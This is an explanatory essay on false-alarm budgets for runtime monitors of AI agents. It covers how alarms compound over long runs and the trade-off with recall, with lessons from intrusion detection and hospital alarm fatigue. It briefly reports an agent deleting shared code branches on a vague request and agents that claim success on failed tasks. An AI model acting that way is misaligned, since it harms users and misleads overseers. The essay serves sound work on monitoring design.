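# False alarm budgets for runtime monitors of AI agents as trajectories grow longer

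## Why false alarms add up over a long run

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task step by step. It runs a command, reads the result, and picks the next command. A runtime monitor is a second system that scores the agent's actions while it works, or soon after it finishes, and raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. Some alarms are false, meaning the behaviour was harmless. The false alarm budget is the number or rate of false alarms that whoever deploys the monitor decides to accept.

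A step is one action by the agent and its result. The action is usually a call to a tool, such as a command line or a web browser. A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps in one run. A monitor that checks every step has a chance of being wrong each time, and agents now take many steps.

### What a monitor does

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a run adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete the matches. The monitor, a language model used as a classifier, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and evaluates a risky call before it runs. It would block the deletion because the request was vague,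 the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. If the user had explicitly asked to delete the shared branches, the same block would have been a false alarm.

The harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. The mildest response is a log entry that somebody may read later. Claude Code blocks the flagged action and tells the agent why, and the agent usually finds another way, so a false alarm leads to one retry. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) lists heavier responses, which include halting the model's output, passing the case to a stronger verifier, or calling in a human reviewer. A needless halt can waste hours of work. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The company says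 this rate sounds small but would be a serious problem on long tasks if every false positive ended the session.

### The compounding formula

The 0.4% figure is a per-step false-alarm rate, the share of harmless steps on which the monitor raises an alarm. The per-trajectory false-alarm rate is the share of harmless trajectories in which the monitor raises at least one alarm. Schirmer and colleagues define it as the probability that the score crosses the threshold at any step, given that the whole sequence is safe.

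Suppose a harmless trajectory has T steps, and the monitor raises an alarm on each with probability p, independently of the others. It stays silent on one step with probability 1 − p. To stay silent throughout, it must do so T times running, which has probability (1 − p)^T. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^T.

With a per-step false alarm rate p of 0.4%, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 4% over 10 steps, 33% over 100 and 98% over 1,000. While Tp is small, this chance is close to Tp, so doubling the number of steps T roughly doubles it. As T grows further, the chance levels off because a probability cannot exceed one.

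Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) saw this effect while studying a different question in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They had eight language models check solutions to hard physics problems step by step, and counted a solution as flagged if the model flagged any step. DeepSeek's v4flash flagged about 82% of the error-free solutions. Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged only 3.3%, so a good monitor can keep the false alarm rate low on a short piece of reasoning. But if a hundred error-free solutions were joined into one chain, and false alarms were independent across solutions, even Fable 5 would flag about 97% of such chains.

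### How long runs have become

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, published logs of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between September 2025 and June 2026. The lengths vary enormously. Applying the formula to them at 0.4% per call gives this:

| Session length in the logs of Zhu and colleagues | Tool calls | Chance of at least one false alarm |
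|---|---|---|
| Median | 25 | 10% |
| 90th percentile | 176 | 51% |
| 99th percentile | 1,438 | 99.7% |

These figures are too high for Claude Code, perhaps much too high. File reads and edits inside the project folder pass automatically without going through the classifier, so T should count only the calls the classifier checks. The figures also depend on what counts as a run. A session can contain many user requests, and a single request at the 99th percentile takes 113 tool calls. If a run is one request of that length, the 99.7% falls to 36%.

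Other logs are longer. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 91,469 tool calls in 107 Claude Code sessions, or about 855 per session, including calls by sub-agents. The sessions came from only one team of six people building one product, and an average like this depends heavily on the longest sessions. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, one of the longest runs took more than 1,000 steps. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent left in charge of a small app company for 24 hours made 1,129 tool calls. At that pace, an agent would reach 10,000 calls in about nine days. A thousand steps is therefore already ordinary for a long run, and ten thousand is a modest extrapolation.

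### The formula in reverse

A developer who wants false alarms in no more than a fraction α of harmless trajectories can solve the formula for p:

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/T), which is very nearly α/T when α is small.

To keep false alarms to at most 1% of trajectories, a monitor can raise them on no more than about 1 in 100,000 steps when trajectories are 1,000 steps long, and about 1 in a million when they are 10,000 steps long. Those rates are 400 and 4,000 times lower than the rate Anthropic measured.

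Rates this small are hard to verify. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a benchmark of fraud detection for agents that spend money, uses a rule of thumb called the rule of three: if a monitor raises no alarms on n harmless cases, then with 95% confidence its true false alarm rate is below about 3/n. Zero alarms in 80 cases therefore supports a claim of at most 3.8%. To support a claim of at most 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 harmless steps without an alarm. Zero alarms in 10,000 harmless calls would support only a claim of at most 3 in 10,000.

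### When steps are not independent

The derivation multiplied probabilities, which is valid only if alarms at different steps are independent. For agents, they rarely are. A monitor usually rereads much of the same history at each step, so something harmless but unusual near the start, such as a test file full of fake passwords, can set it off repeatedly. Alarm rates also vary by task, because legitimate security work looks suspicious at far more steps than correcting spelling does. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) therefore assume in *E-valuator* that step scores have complex dependencies over time.

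Without independence, p and T only bound the per-trajectory rate. If every step has false-alarm rate p, the per-trajectory rate is at least p, because a trajectory with an alarm on step one already counts as a false alarm. It equals p when the alarms all coincide, so that either every step of a trajectory sets off the monitor or none does. The rate is at most Tp, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances (the union bound), and it is also at most 1. It equals Tp when no trajectory has more than one alarm. For p of 0.4% and 1,000 steps, the rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 100%, a range too wide to be much use.

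Clustering can make a large difference within that range. If the 1,000 steps are divided into 100 blocks of ten, and each block sets off either ten alarms or none, there are only 100 independent chances for a false alarm. With the per-step rate still at 0.4%, the per-trajectory rate falls from 98% to about 33%. Differences between tasks have a similar effect. If one trajectory in ten has a per-step rate of 4% and the other nine have a rate of zero, the average is still 0.4%, but only about 10% of 1,000-step trajectories contain an alarm.

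*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) measures how strongly false alarms cluster in practice. It tests a probe, a small classifier trained to detect from a model's internal activity that the agent is about to leak information. With the probe set to flag 5% of harmless calls, about 69% of episodes would contain at least one flag if flags were independent. The observed figure was 59%, so the flags cluster, but only weakly. Clusters of ten would have lowered the figure to about 11%. This is one probe on one model, and other monitors may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to count on correlation to offset a per-step rate that is too high.

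A developer who doesn't know how scores at different steps depend on each other can set the per-step rate to α/T. By the union bound, this keeps the per-trajectory rate from exceeding α under any pattern of dependence. However, it can make the monitor stricter than necessary. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which monitors the successive steps by which an image generator produces a picture, explains that scores at nearby steps can overlap so much that the true rate ends up far below α. The developer can instead take the highest score from each of a set of harmless trajectories and use those maxima to set the threshold, which accounts for dependence automatically. This method also needs much less data. With a separate threshold for each step, the α/T method requires at least T/α − 1 harmless trajectories, while the method of maxima requires 1/α − 1. For 18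 steps and a 5% limit, that is 359 trajectories compared with 19. For 1,000 steps and a 1% limit, it would be 99,999 compared with 99.

### What a stricter threshold costs

A monitor that raises its threshold to avoid false alarms also misses more real harm. An idealised model shows how much more. Let the monitor score each step on its own. Harmless steps get scores from a normal distribution centred on 0, harmful steps get scores from a normal distribution centred on 3, and both have unit variance. Recall is the share of harmful steps above the threshold. If the per-trajectory limit stays at 1% and steps are independent, recall falls with the length of the run as follows:

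| Steps in the run | Permitted per-step rate | Threshold | Recall on a harmful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 75% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 46% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 4.75 | 4% |

The threshold only about doubles from top to bottom, but it passes the centre of the harmful scores at a run length of about ten steps. In longer runs, the monitor catches only unusually blatant cases.

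Real monitors behave much like this. At its looser setting, the probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* catches 31 of the 38 calls that leak information (82%) and raises a false alarm on 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent refuses to leak. At a setting strict enough for halting an agent, it catches 21% of the leaks and flags 0.1% of the calls in those refusal episodes. Two normal curves fitted to the first pair of rates predict that the stricter setting would catch about 28%, which is close given that the test contained only 38 leaks. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), which studies how to detect coding agents stuck in repetitive loops, reports a threshold that caught 11.3% of failures with no false alarms in its test data. Its main monitor uses more rules and tolerates some false alarms. That monitor's reported F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share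 of alarms that are real), is 0.904, which implies that it catches at least 82% of failures.

Sometimes no usable threshold is strict enough. The fraud monitor in *Agentic Commerce Bench* produces a limited set of distinct scores, and a fair number of innocent sessions share the highest one. Its designers wanted to block fewer than 1% of innocent sessions, but the only threshold that guaranteed this was above every score in the data and would have blocked nothing. They accepted some overshoot, and two of their three trials blocked 1.5% and 1.9% of innocent sessions. A language model that grades each step from 1 to 10 could easily have the same defect, and then no threshold that flags anything would lower its false alarm rate to 1 in 100,000.

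The table assumes that the harm happens in a single step, so it understates the chance of detection when harm spreads over several. If the monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching the harm on each of ten steps, the chance of catching it at least once is about 65%. Tests that accumulate evidence from step to step, like the one Sadhuka and colleagues propose, are more efficient at catching harm of this kind. However, real harmless scores probably include more extreme outliers than a normal curve would produce, which would push the threshold up further and make detection less likely than the table shows.

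A better detector also helps more than the table might suggest. To keep recall at 75% under a 1% per-trajectory limit, the two curves have to be 3 units apart for a single step, 4.9 for 1,000 steps, and 5.4 for 10,000. The hard part is the initial increase from 3 to about 5, after which each further tenfold increase in length requires only about half a unit more.

### Per step, per trajectory, per reviewer-hour

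Whether it matters that false alarms add up over a long run depends on the unit of the developer's false alarm budget, and the right unit depends on what an alarm triggers.

A per-step budget suits alarms whose effects are small and local. If each false alarm causes one retry, a 0.4% rate wastes about one step in 250, whether the run has 100 steps or 10,000. The longer run will almost certainly have at least one false alarm, but this is harmless because the first alarm only causes a retry, like any later one.

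If an alarm ends the run or sends all of it for inspection, only the first alarm counts, so the false alarm budget applies to the whole trajectory. Research monitors often use this kind of budget, with loose limits. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) allows alerts on a nominal 10% of successful runs and catches between 56% and 93% of failing ones, depending on the benchmark. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports false alarms on 13.64% of the runs that needed no intervention. These rates may be tolerable when the aim is to save computing costs by stopping failing runs early, but an operator whose agents do a week of work at a time would be unlikely to accept losing one good run in seven or ten. Tightening the limit lowers recall here too. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, the fraud monitor's recall is 0.69 when it may send 20% of sessions to review, 0.44 at 10%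 and at 5%, and 0.26 at 1%.

When people have to review the alarms, their time is limited, so the natural budget is a number of alarms per reviewer-hour. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses a similar budget, fixing the share of all runs that a detector may flag for review. Its detector looks for runs in which the agent reports success on a task it has failed. Flagging 10% of runs catches 72% of these cases, and flagging 5% catches 51%. At 10%, half of the flagged runs are false alarms, though this proportion depends on how common such failures are as well as on the detector.

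Even when the share of runs with a false alarm is known, reviewers' workload depends on how many runs there are and how long they last, and both can grow while the number of reviewers stays the same. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use Codex, found that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day by running several agents at once. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, an average request took 10.8 tool calls and 4.3 minutes, or roughly 150 calls per hour. If the two kinds of use are comparable, one such employee's agents make more than 10,000 calls a day. A monitor with a 0.4% false-alarm rate that checked every call would produce about 43 false alarms a day for that one employee.

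Clustering does not reduce the expected number of false alarms, which is the number of harmless steps times p even if alarms at different steps are correlated. If false alarms come in groups of ten, fewer trajectories contain any, but those that do contain more. Reviewers therefore get just as many alarms unless the system merges repeated ones. For a fixed number of steps, the total also doesn't depend on how long each run is. At a rate of 0.4%, one run of 10,000 steps produces about forty false alarms, and so do a hundred runs of 100 steps combined.

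## Network intrusion detection: choosing the unit in which false alarms are counted

People working in network security faced this problem long before AI agents existed. An intrusion detection system reads records of activity on computers, or on the network between them, and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. Almost everything it reads is harmless. The arithmetic is the same as for an agent monitor, except that an agent's run ends and network traffic doesn't. A developer can therefore measure the share of harmless agent runs that contain a false alarm, but whoever measures an intrusion detector has to pick some other unit, such as a packet, a connection or a day. The same detector can look excellent or useless depending on which unit they pick.

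### The base-rate fallacy

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations and about two dozen users. He assumed that it would write a million audit records a day, each logging one event, such as a program opening a file. He also assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. He took the figure of ten from an earlier study of system logs and based the others on his own judgement of what was reasonable. On these assumptions, the base rate, which is the share of all records that belong to an intrusion, is 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

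Axelsson wanted to know how far an operator could trust an alarm, which is a question about precision. Bayes' rule gives the precision from the base rate b, the recall R and the per-record false-alarm rate p:

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)p).

The numerator is the share of all records that are harmful and set off an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and set one off anyway. Because b is tiny, 1 − b is practically 1, and everything depends on how p compares with bR. With Axelsson's base rate, the formula gives:

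| Per-record false-alarm rate | Precision if recall is 100% | Precision if recall is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in a million | 95% | 93% |

Axelsson's results match these, except that he rounds 66.7% down to 66%. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate below 2 in 100,000 before most of its alarms are real. For a detector with 70% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, raising recall to 100% adds nine percentage points to precision, while cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold adds 35.

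The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the harm is. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that gives the right answer 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

Operators can lose trust in a monitor even when it raises few enough false alarms to investigate them all. At one point Axelsson groups his records into "events" of ten, so that the installation produces 100,000 events a day and each intrusion fills one event. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 events would produce 100 false alarms a day. Somebody could investigate them all, but only 2 of every 102 alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected operators to stop caring long before the proportion of false alarms got that high. He had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of people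 who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false.

Grouping records into events leaves the base rate at 2 in 100,000, but it can change the precision. Suppose a detector with perfect recall judges every record separately, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. It raises 20 true alarms and about 10 false ones a day, so its precision is 67%. Now suppose the operator's screen merges the ten alarms from each intrusion into one, while the false alarms stay separate because they are unrelated. The operator then has about 12 alarms to investigate, two of them real, so the precision is 17%. Axelsson admits that he had "somewhat skirted" the question of how much data makes up one unit.

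### Rare harm in long runs

Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would write more records while intrusions were unlikely to multiply at the same pace. The same reasoning carries over to agents. Let q be the average number of harmful steps per trajectory, and suppose it is small. In trajectories of T steps, the base rate per step is q/T, and Bayes' rule becomes approximately

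precision = qR / (qR + Tp).

If q stays the same as runs get longer, p has to shrink in proportion to 1/T to keep precision steady. A fixed limit on the per-trajectory false-alarm rate requires nearly the same reduction. But if every step carries the same risk of harm, q grows with T, and precision stays the same without any change in p. So how strict a monitor must be on long runs to keep its alarms believable depends partly on whether long runs contain more harm than short ones.

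The formula also shows that most alarms can be false even under a limit that sounds strict. Suppose one trajectory in 1,000 contains a harmful step, and the monitor flags every such trajectory but also raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless ones. It then raises about ten false alarms for each real one, so its precision is about 9%. To make half the alarms real, the developer would have to lower the limit from 1% to about 0.1%. For trajectories of 1,000 steps, that is about one false alarm per million steps.

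### The DARPA evaluations and alarms per day

In 1998 and 1999 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had MIT's Lincoln Laboratory test the intrusion detectors it was funding. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lippmann, Fried et al., 2000) describes the first test. The laboratory built a private network that imitated the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet, and launched attacks on it. Research groups tuned their detectors on seven weeks of data with the attacks labelled, then returned a score for each connection in two weeks of unlabelled data. For each threshold, the evaluators counted the normal sessions that scored above it, divided that count by the ten days of the test to get false alarms per day, and plotted recall against this rate.

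They chose this measure because they cared about workload. In their view, a single administrator can easily handle one false alarm a day, but hundreds a day make a system almost unusable because analysts spend hours dismissing alarms they no longer believe. Lippmann (1999) also used false alarms per day to present the project's goal, which was to reduce them by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The best system looked good by this standard, catching about 75% of the attacks with fewer than two false alarms a day. In a parallel test, a keyword-matching system developed by the government raised more than 3,000 a day and caught roughly 5%.

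The 1998 data contained about 66,000 normal sessions a day, so two false alarms a day is about 3 in 100,000 sessions, close to the rate Axelsson asked for. A hundred a day, the limit of what the evaluators thought bearable, is only 0.15% of sessions.

The best system's precision was high partly because attacks were unusually common in the test, with 120 in ten days. The system detected 75% of them, or nine a day, with at most two false alarms a day, so at least 82% of its alarms were real. With only two attacks a day, as in Axelsson's scenario, it would average 1.5 detections a day for the same two false alarms, and its precision could be as low as 43%.

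The same conversion is impossible for the second test, because its scoring method left no count of the harmless items that each detector judged and passed over, and so nothing to divide the false alarms by. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) explains that the evaluators stopped labelling individual connections and required a detector to report only the time of each alarm, the machine under attack and a score. The old method had forced participants to match every alarm to a connection, which was often complicated, and it could not cover attacks launched from a machine's own console, which produce no network traffic. Almost all the systems reached their best recall at or below ten false alarms a day, but the evaluators warned that light, steady traffic and three weeks of tuning might explain such low numbers.

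### A percentage of what?

*Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000) criticizes both evaluations at length. McHugh objected to counting false alarms per day because the count depends on how much traffic passes the detector. Changing the timestamps on the same test data could produce any number of false alarms per day. He estimated that the simulated base carried a few tens of kilobits per second, while an engineering school with about 1,000 computers carried about ten megabits per second. He thought the same detectors might raise ten to a hundred times as many false alarms a day on networks with megabit rates. A detector can also score well by examining less traffic. Some systems in the 1998 test looked at only a few types of traffic, and McHugh found no sign that the published results allowed for this.

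He traced the measure to word spotting, in which software picks out chosen words in recorded speech. The Lincoln group had worked in that field. Stephen Moshier, who co-founded a company that used the measure in the 1970s, told him that the company's military customer believed a listener could cope with alarms only up to a certain average rate. Moshier called this "a model of the user, not a model of the incoming voice signals".

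McHugh wanted to divide the number of false alarms by the number of decisions the detector makes. He defined the unit as the body of information the detector uses to decide whether to raise an alarm. The unit is the packet if the detector searches each packet separately for a suspicious string, and the session if it follows a connection from start to finish before deciding. DARPA had set a goal of 0.1% for false alarms, and McHugh said it was up to the agency to specify "0.1% of what".

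A small example shows how much the choice of unit matters. Suppose a network carries a million packets a day in 20,000 sessions of 50 packets each, and two of the sessions are attacks. A detector catches both and raises 100 false alarms, each in a different session.

| How to count the false alarms | Result |
|---|---|
| Per harmless packet | 0.01% |
| Per harmless session | 0.5% |
| Per day | 100 |
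| As a share of all alarms | 98% |

The first row makes the detector look excellent because it is right on 99.99% of packets. The last row describes what the operator experiences. If traffic and attacks both grow tenfold, the three percentages stay the same but the operator gets 1,000 false alarms a day. On the original network, DARPA's 0.1% goal would allow 1,000 false alarms a day for a detector that judges packets and 20 for one that judges sessions. Two detectors could therefore both just meet the goal while one creates fifty times as much work as the other.

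Some critics of Axelsson pointed out that a detector can skip kinds of traffic that cannot contain an attack, which leaves far fewer cases to judge and makes a higher error rate tolerable. McHugh partly accepted this. If a filter in the example clears 990,000 packets without error, the same 100 false alarms amount to 1% of the packets the detector examines, but the operator still has 100 false alarms to handle. Claude Code's exemption for routine file operations likewise raises the false alarm rate per checked call.

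Mell, Hu and colleagues (2003), including three members of the Lincoln team, give the evaluators' reply in *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*. They argue that the right unit depends on how a detector extracts information from its input, which an outsider often cannot determine for a commercial product. They conclude that it is probably better for evaluations to plot recall against false alarms per unit of time. They concede that the result is not a true ROC curve, which plots recall against false-alarm probability.

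This is a good defence of counting per day when the detector is a closed product, but it doesn't deal with the dependence on traffic. Publishing the volume of traffic next to the count, as McHugh asked, would easily fix that. He didn't object to measuring workload, and suggested counting all alarms, since real ones take time too, or converting them into hours of an operator's work. The same kind of information would make results for agent monitors comparable. A developer who reports 40 false alarms a day should also report how many steps the monitor checked and whether it judged single calls or whole transcripts, because the number of alarms at a rate of 0.1% can differ as much between calls and transcripts as it does between packets and sessions.

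### What analysts call a false positive

All of these rates depend on agreement about which alarms are false. McHugh doubted this agreement too, because the 1998 evaluation had no written security policy for its simulated base. Without one, he argued, whether some hostile-looking actions are attacks is a matter of opinion. An intruder may begin by probing a machine to find out which services it offers, but such probing can also be an ordinary part of internet traffic.

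Analysts in security operations centres, the teams that handle an organisation's alarms, deal with this ambiguity daily. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) examines how they regard the alarms their tools produce. Many of the alarms that analysts call false positives are "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detects the behaviour it was designed to detect, but that behaviour has a legitimate explanation, as when an administrator scans the company's own network for weaknesses. More accurate pattern-matching would not prevent this alarm, because recognising the scan as legitimate requires knowledge of the organisation. Similarly, in Anthropic's example, whether it is a mistake to block the deletion of shared code branches depends only on what the user requested. Alahmadi and colleagues recommend alarms that analysts can interpret, which they expect to reduce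 burnout and improve decisions. Their study is qualitative, so the 99% in its title is not a measured rate.

Failed attacks are another borderline case. If an attacker tries to exploit a flaw that the organisation repaired years ago, the alarm is correct, but there may be nothing for anyone to do. Mell and colleagues note that many detectors do not distinguish failed attacks from successful ones. Whether failed attacks count as false alarms can greatly change the total. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million alerts from the operations centre of a supercomputing facility over four years, or about 79,000 a day. The facility has 227 reports of true attacks from 2002 to 2022, roughly one a month. If that pace held during the four years, there were about 2.5 million alerts for every reported attack. Some of the other alerts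 accurately recorded failed attempts, so it would be wrong to call them all false, but an analyst looking for successful break-ins still has to sort through them.

Human reviewers also make errors. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of an operations centre real alarms that the centre had received, and asked whether each indicated a true security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases, though they could rarely give a correct justification. The sample was small and came from a single centre, and the error rate may have differed between real and false alarms.

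If a reviewer were right 83% of the time on both real and false alarms, the base-rate fallacy would recur at the review stage. With perfect recall and 100 false alarms a day, Axelsson's detector would send the reviewer two real alarms and 100 false ones each day. The reviewer would pass on about 1.7 of the real alarms and 17 of the false ones, so only 9% of the alarms passed on would be real. With one false alarm a day instead of 100, about 91% would be real.

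## Hospital bedside monitors: what frequent false alarms do to the people who answer them

A reviewer who is right 83% of the time may become less accurate when nearly every alarm is false. Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals, where nurses have worked with unreliable alarms for decades and researchers have counted the alarms and timed the responses. Clinicians use the term "alarm fatigue" for the decline in people's attention and response when most of the alarms they see need no action.

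Monitoring an intensive care patient is much like monitoring a long agent run. A bedside monitor tracks the patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen for days, and sounds an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit or the software detects a dangerous rhythm. At 80 beats a minute, a heart beats about 115,000 times a day, so even a tiny error rate per beat produces false alarms every day.

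### Alarms per bed

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013 (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent text messages. The other 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day, about one every eight minutes at each bed.

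Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm by checking the heart traces against blood pressure and other signals, and found that 88.8% were false. The share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping, to 97% for one type of slow heartbeat. They did not check periods without alarms, so the study measures precision but not the miss rate.

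If each heartbeat counts as a step, these monitors had a low false-alarm rate. The 11,251 false alarms occurred over 48,173 hours of monitoring, or about one per 20,000 beats at 80 beats a minute. That rate is about 80 times lower than the per-call rate Anthropic measured for Claude Code. It still meant five to six false alarms per patient per day, and the six kinds of alarm counted here made up only 3% of the alarms that sounded.

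The false alarms were spread very unevenly across patients. Of the 461 patients, 211 had no alarms of these kinds, true or false, while one had 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. If false alarms had occurred independently and at the same rate in every patient, even the patient with the shortest stay, about five hours, would have had a 71% chance of at least one. For the patient with 5,725 alarms, the heart's electrical signal was weak in the limb sensors, so the software kept missing beats that a chest sensor picked up clearly. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

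Many correct alarms were also useless. One patient had a persistently irregular heartbeat of 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the hospital's default limit of 130. Nobody changed the limit, and the monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially lethal rhythm, calls for drug treatment only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for it, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, and all 12 episodes were life-threatening.

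For this reason, hospital researchers often count "actionable" alarms, meaning those that call for someone to act. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found that the actionable share ranged from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care and from 20% to 36% on adult wards.

### Do nurses respond more slowly?

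Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, half of them in intensive care and half on a general ward. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms the same child had set off in the previous two hours.

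| Non-actionable alarms in preceding two hours | Intensive care: median response | Intensive care: 75% answered within | Ward: median response | Ward: 75% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold. On the ward, the median was lowest after the most alarms, but the slowest responses became much slower. The bottom row covers only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. A statistical model fitted to all the response times gives a smaller increase in intensive care, from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes, and an increase from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes on the ward.

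The study was observational, so it can show that slow responses and frequent alarms are correlated, but not that the alarms caused the delay. A nurse who is busy elsewhere may be slow both to answer alarms and to fix the loose sensor causing them. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was.

Even if the alarms did slow the nurses, the nurses may have been using evidence sensibly rather than suffering from fatigue. The alarm counts and response times concern the same child, so a nurse may have learned that this child's alarms rarely mean anything. That wouldn't necessarily slow the nurse's response to other patients. Only 1% of the ward alarms were actionable, so a nurse who assumed that an alarm could wait was nearly always right.

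A larger study by Bonafide's team had partly similar results. They filmed 38 nurses and 100 children, and only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses came sooner if they had already answered an alarm that needed intervention or if the alarm signalled a lethal rhythm. This suggests that they were using judgement. It also reports that they came sooner early in a shift, which fits ordinary tiredness.

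Paine and colleagues found only one other study that compared alarm load with response time. On an adult ward, nurses took 57.6 seconds to reach the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to reach those with the fewest, but exposure to false alarms made no detectable difference. This fits poorly with the "cry wolf" explanation, in which people slow down because earlier alarms were false. The number of alarms may slow nurses down whether or not the alarms are real.

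Alarm fatigue has no agreed definition, as Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, so it is hard to say how much of it a given number of alarms produces.

The figures on alarm-related deaths are worrying but imprecise. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, and ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, notes that 80 of them ended in death. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) adds that a US Food and Drug Administration database recorded more than 560 alarm-related deaths over a recent four-year period. Hospitals under-report such events, so the true numbers are probably higher. But "alarm-related" can also cover unsuitable default settings and devices that sound alike, so the totals don't measure how many patients died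 because staff had stopped paying attention to alarms. Nor can they be compared with the number of patients alarms saved.

### What laboratory experiments add

In experiments that control how many false alarms each person gets, a common finding is that people answer alarms roughly in proportion to how reliable they believe them to be. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton called this "probability matching" in a 1995 paper. Someone who expects a quarter of alarms to be real answers about a quarter of them. If people chose which alarms to answer at random, they would also miss three-quarters of the real ones, but they often have other information to help them choose.

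Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested people who could check for themselves whether an alarm was true. They had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures, which were the times it went out of range. This happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and the other three had an automated aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms, or prone to misses. The aid prone to false alarms caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, while the aid prone to misses raised no false alarms but caught only 8 failures.

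The researchers distinguished compliance, which means acting when the aid raises an alarm, from reliance, which means trusting it when it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. Misses had the expected effect. People with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as people with the perfect aid, but they watched the gauge more and did worse at the joystick task. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. People with the aid prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to real alarms, compared with 0.91 seconds for people with no aid. They also did worse at the joystick task while the aid was silent, which suggests that they no longer trusted it then either.

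They still responded to 93% of the real alarms and only 35% of the false ones. This aid's alarms were false 44% of the time, close to the rate at which Axelsson expected operators to lose faith, but people mostly double-checked the alarms instead of ignoring them. The experiment had only about eight students per group, and failures were far more common than they are in a hospital. But it suggests that when alarms are easy to check, false ones take up people's time before they cause people to miss real failures.

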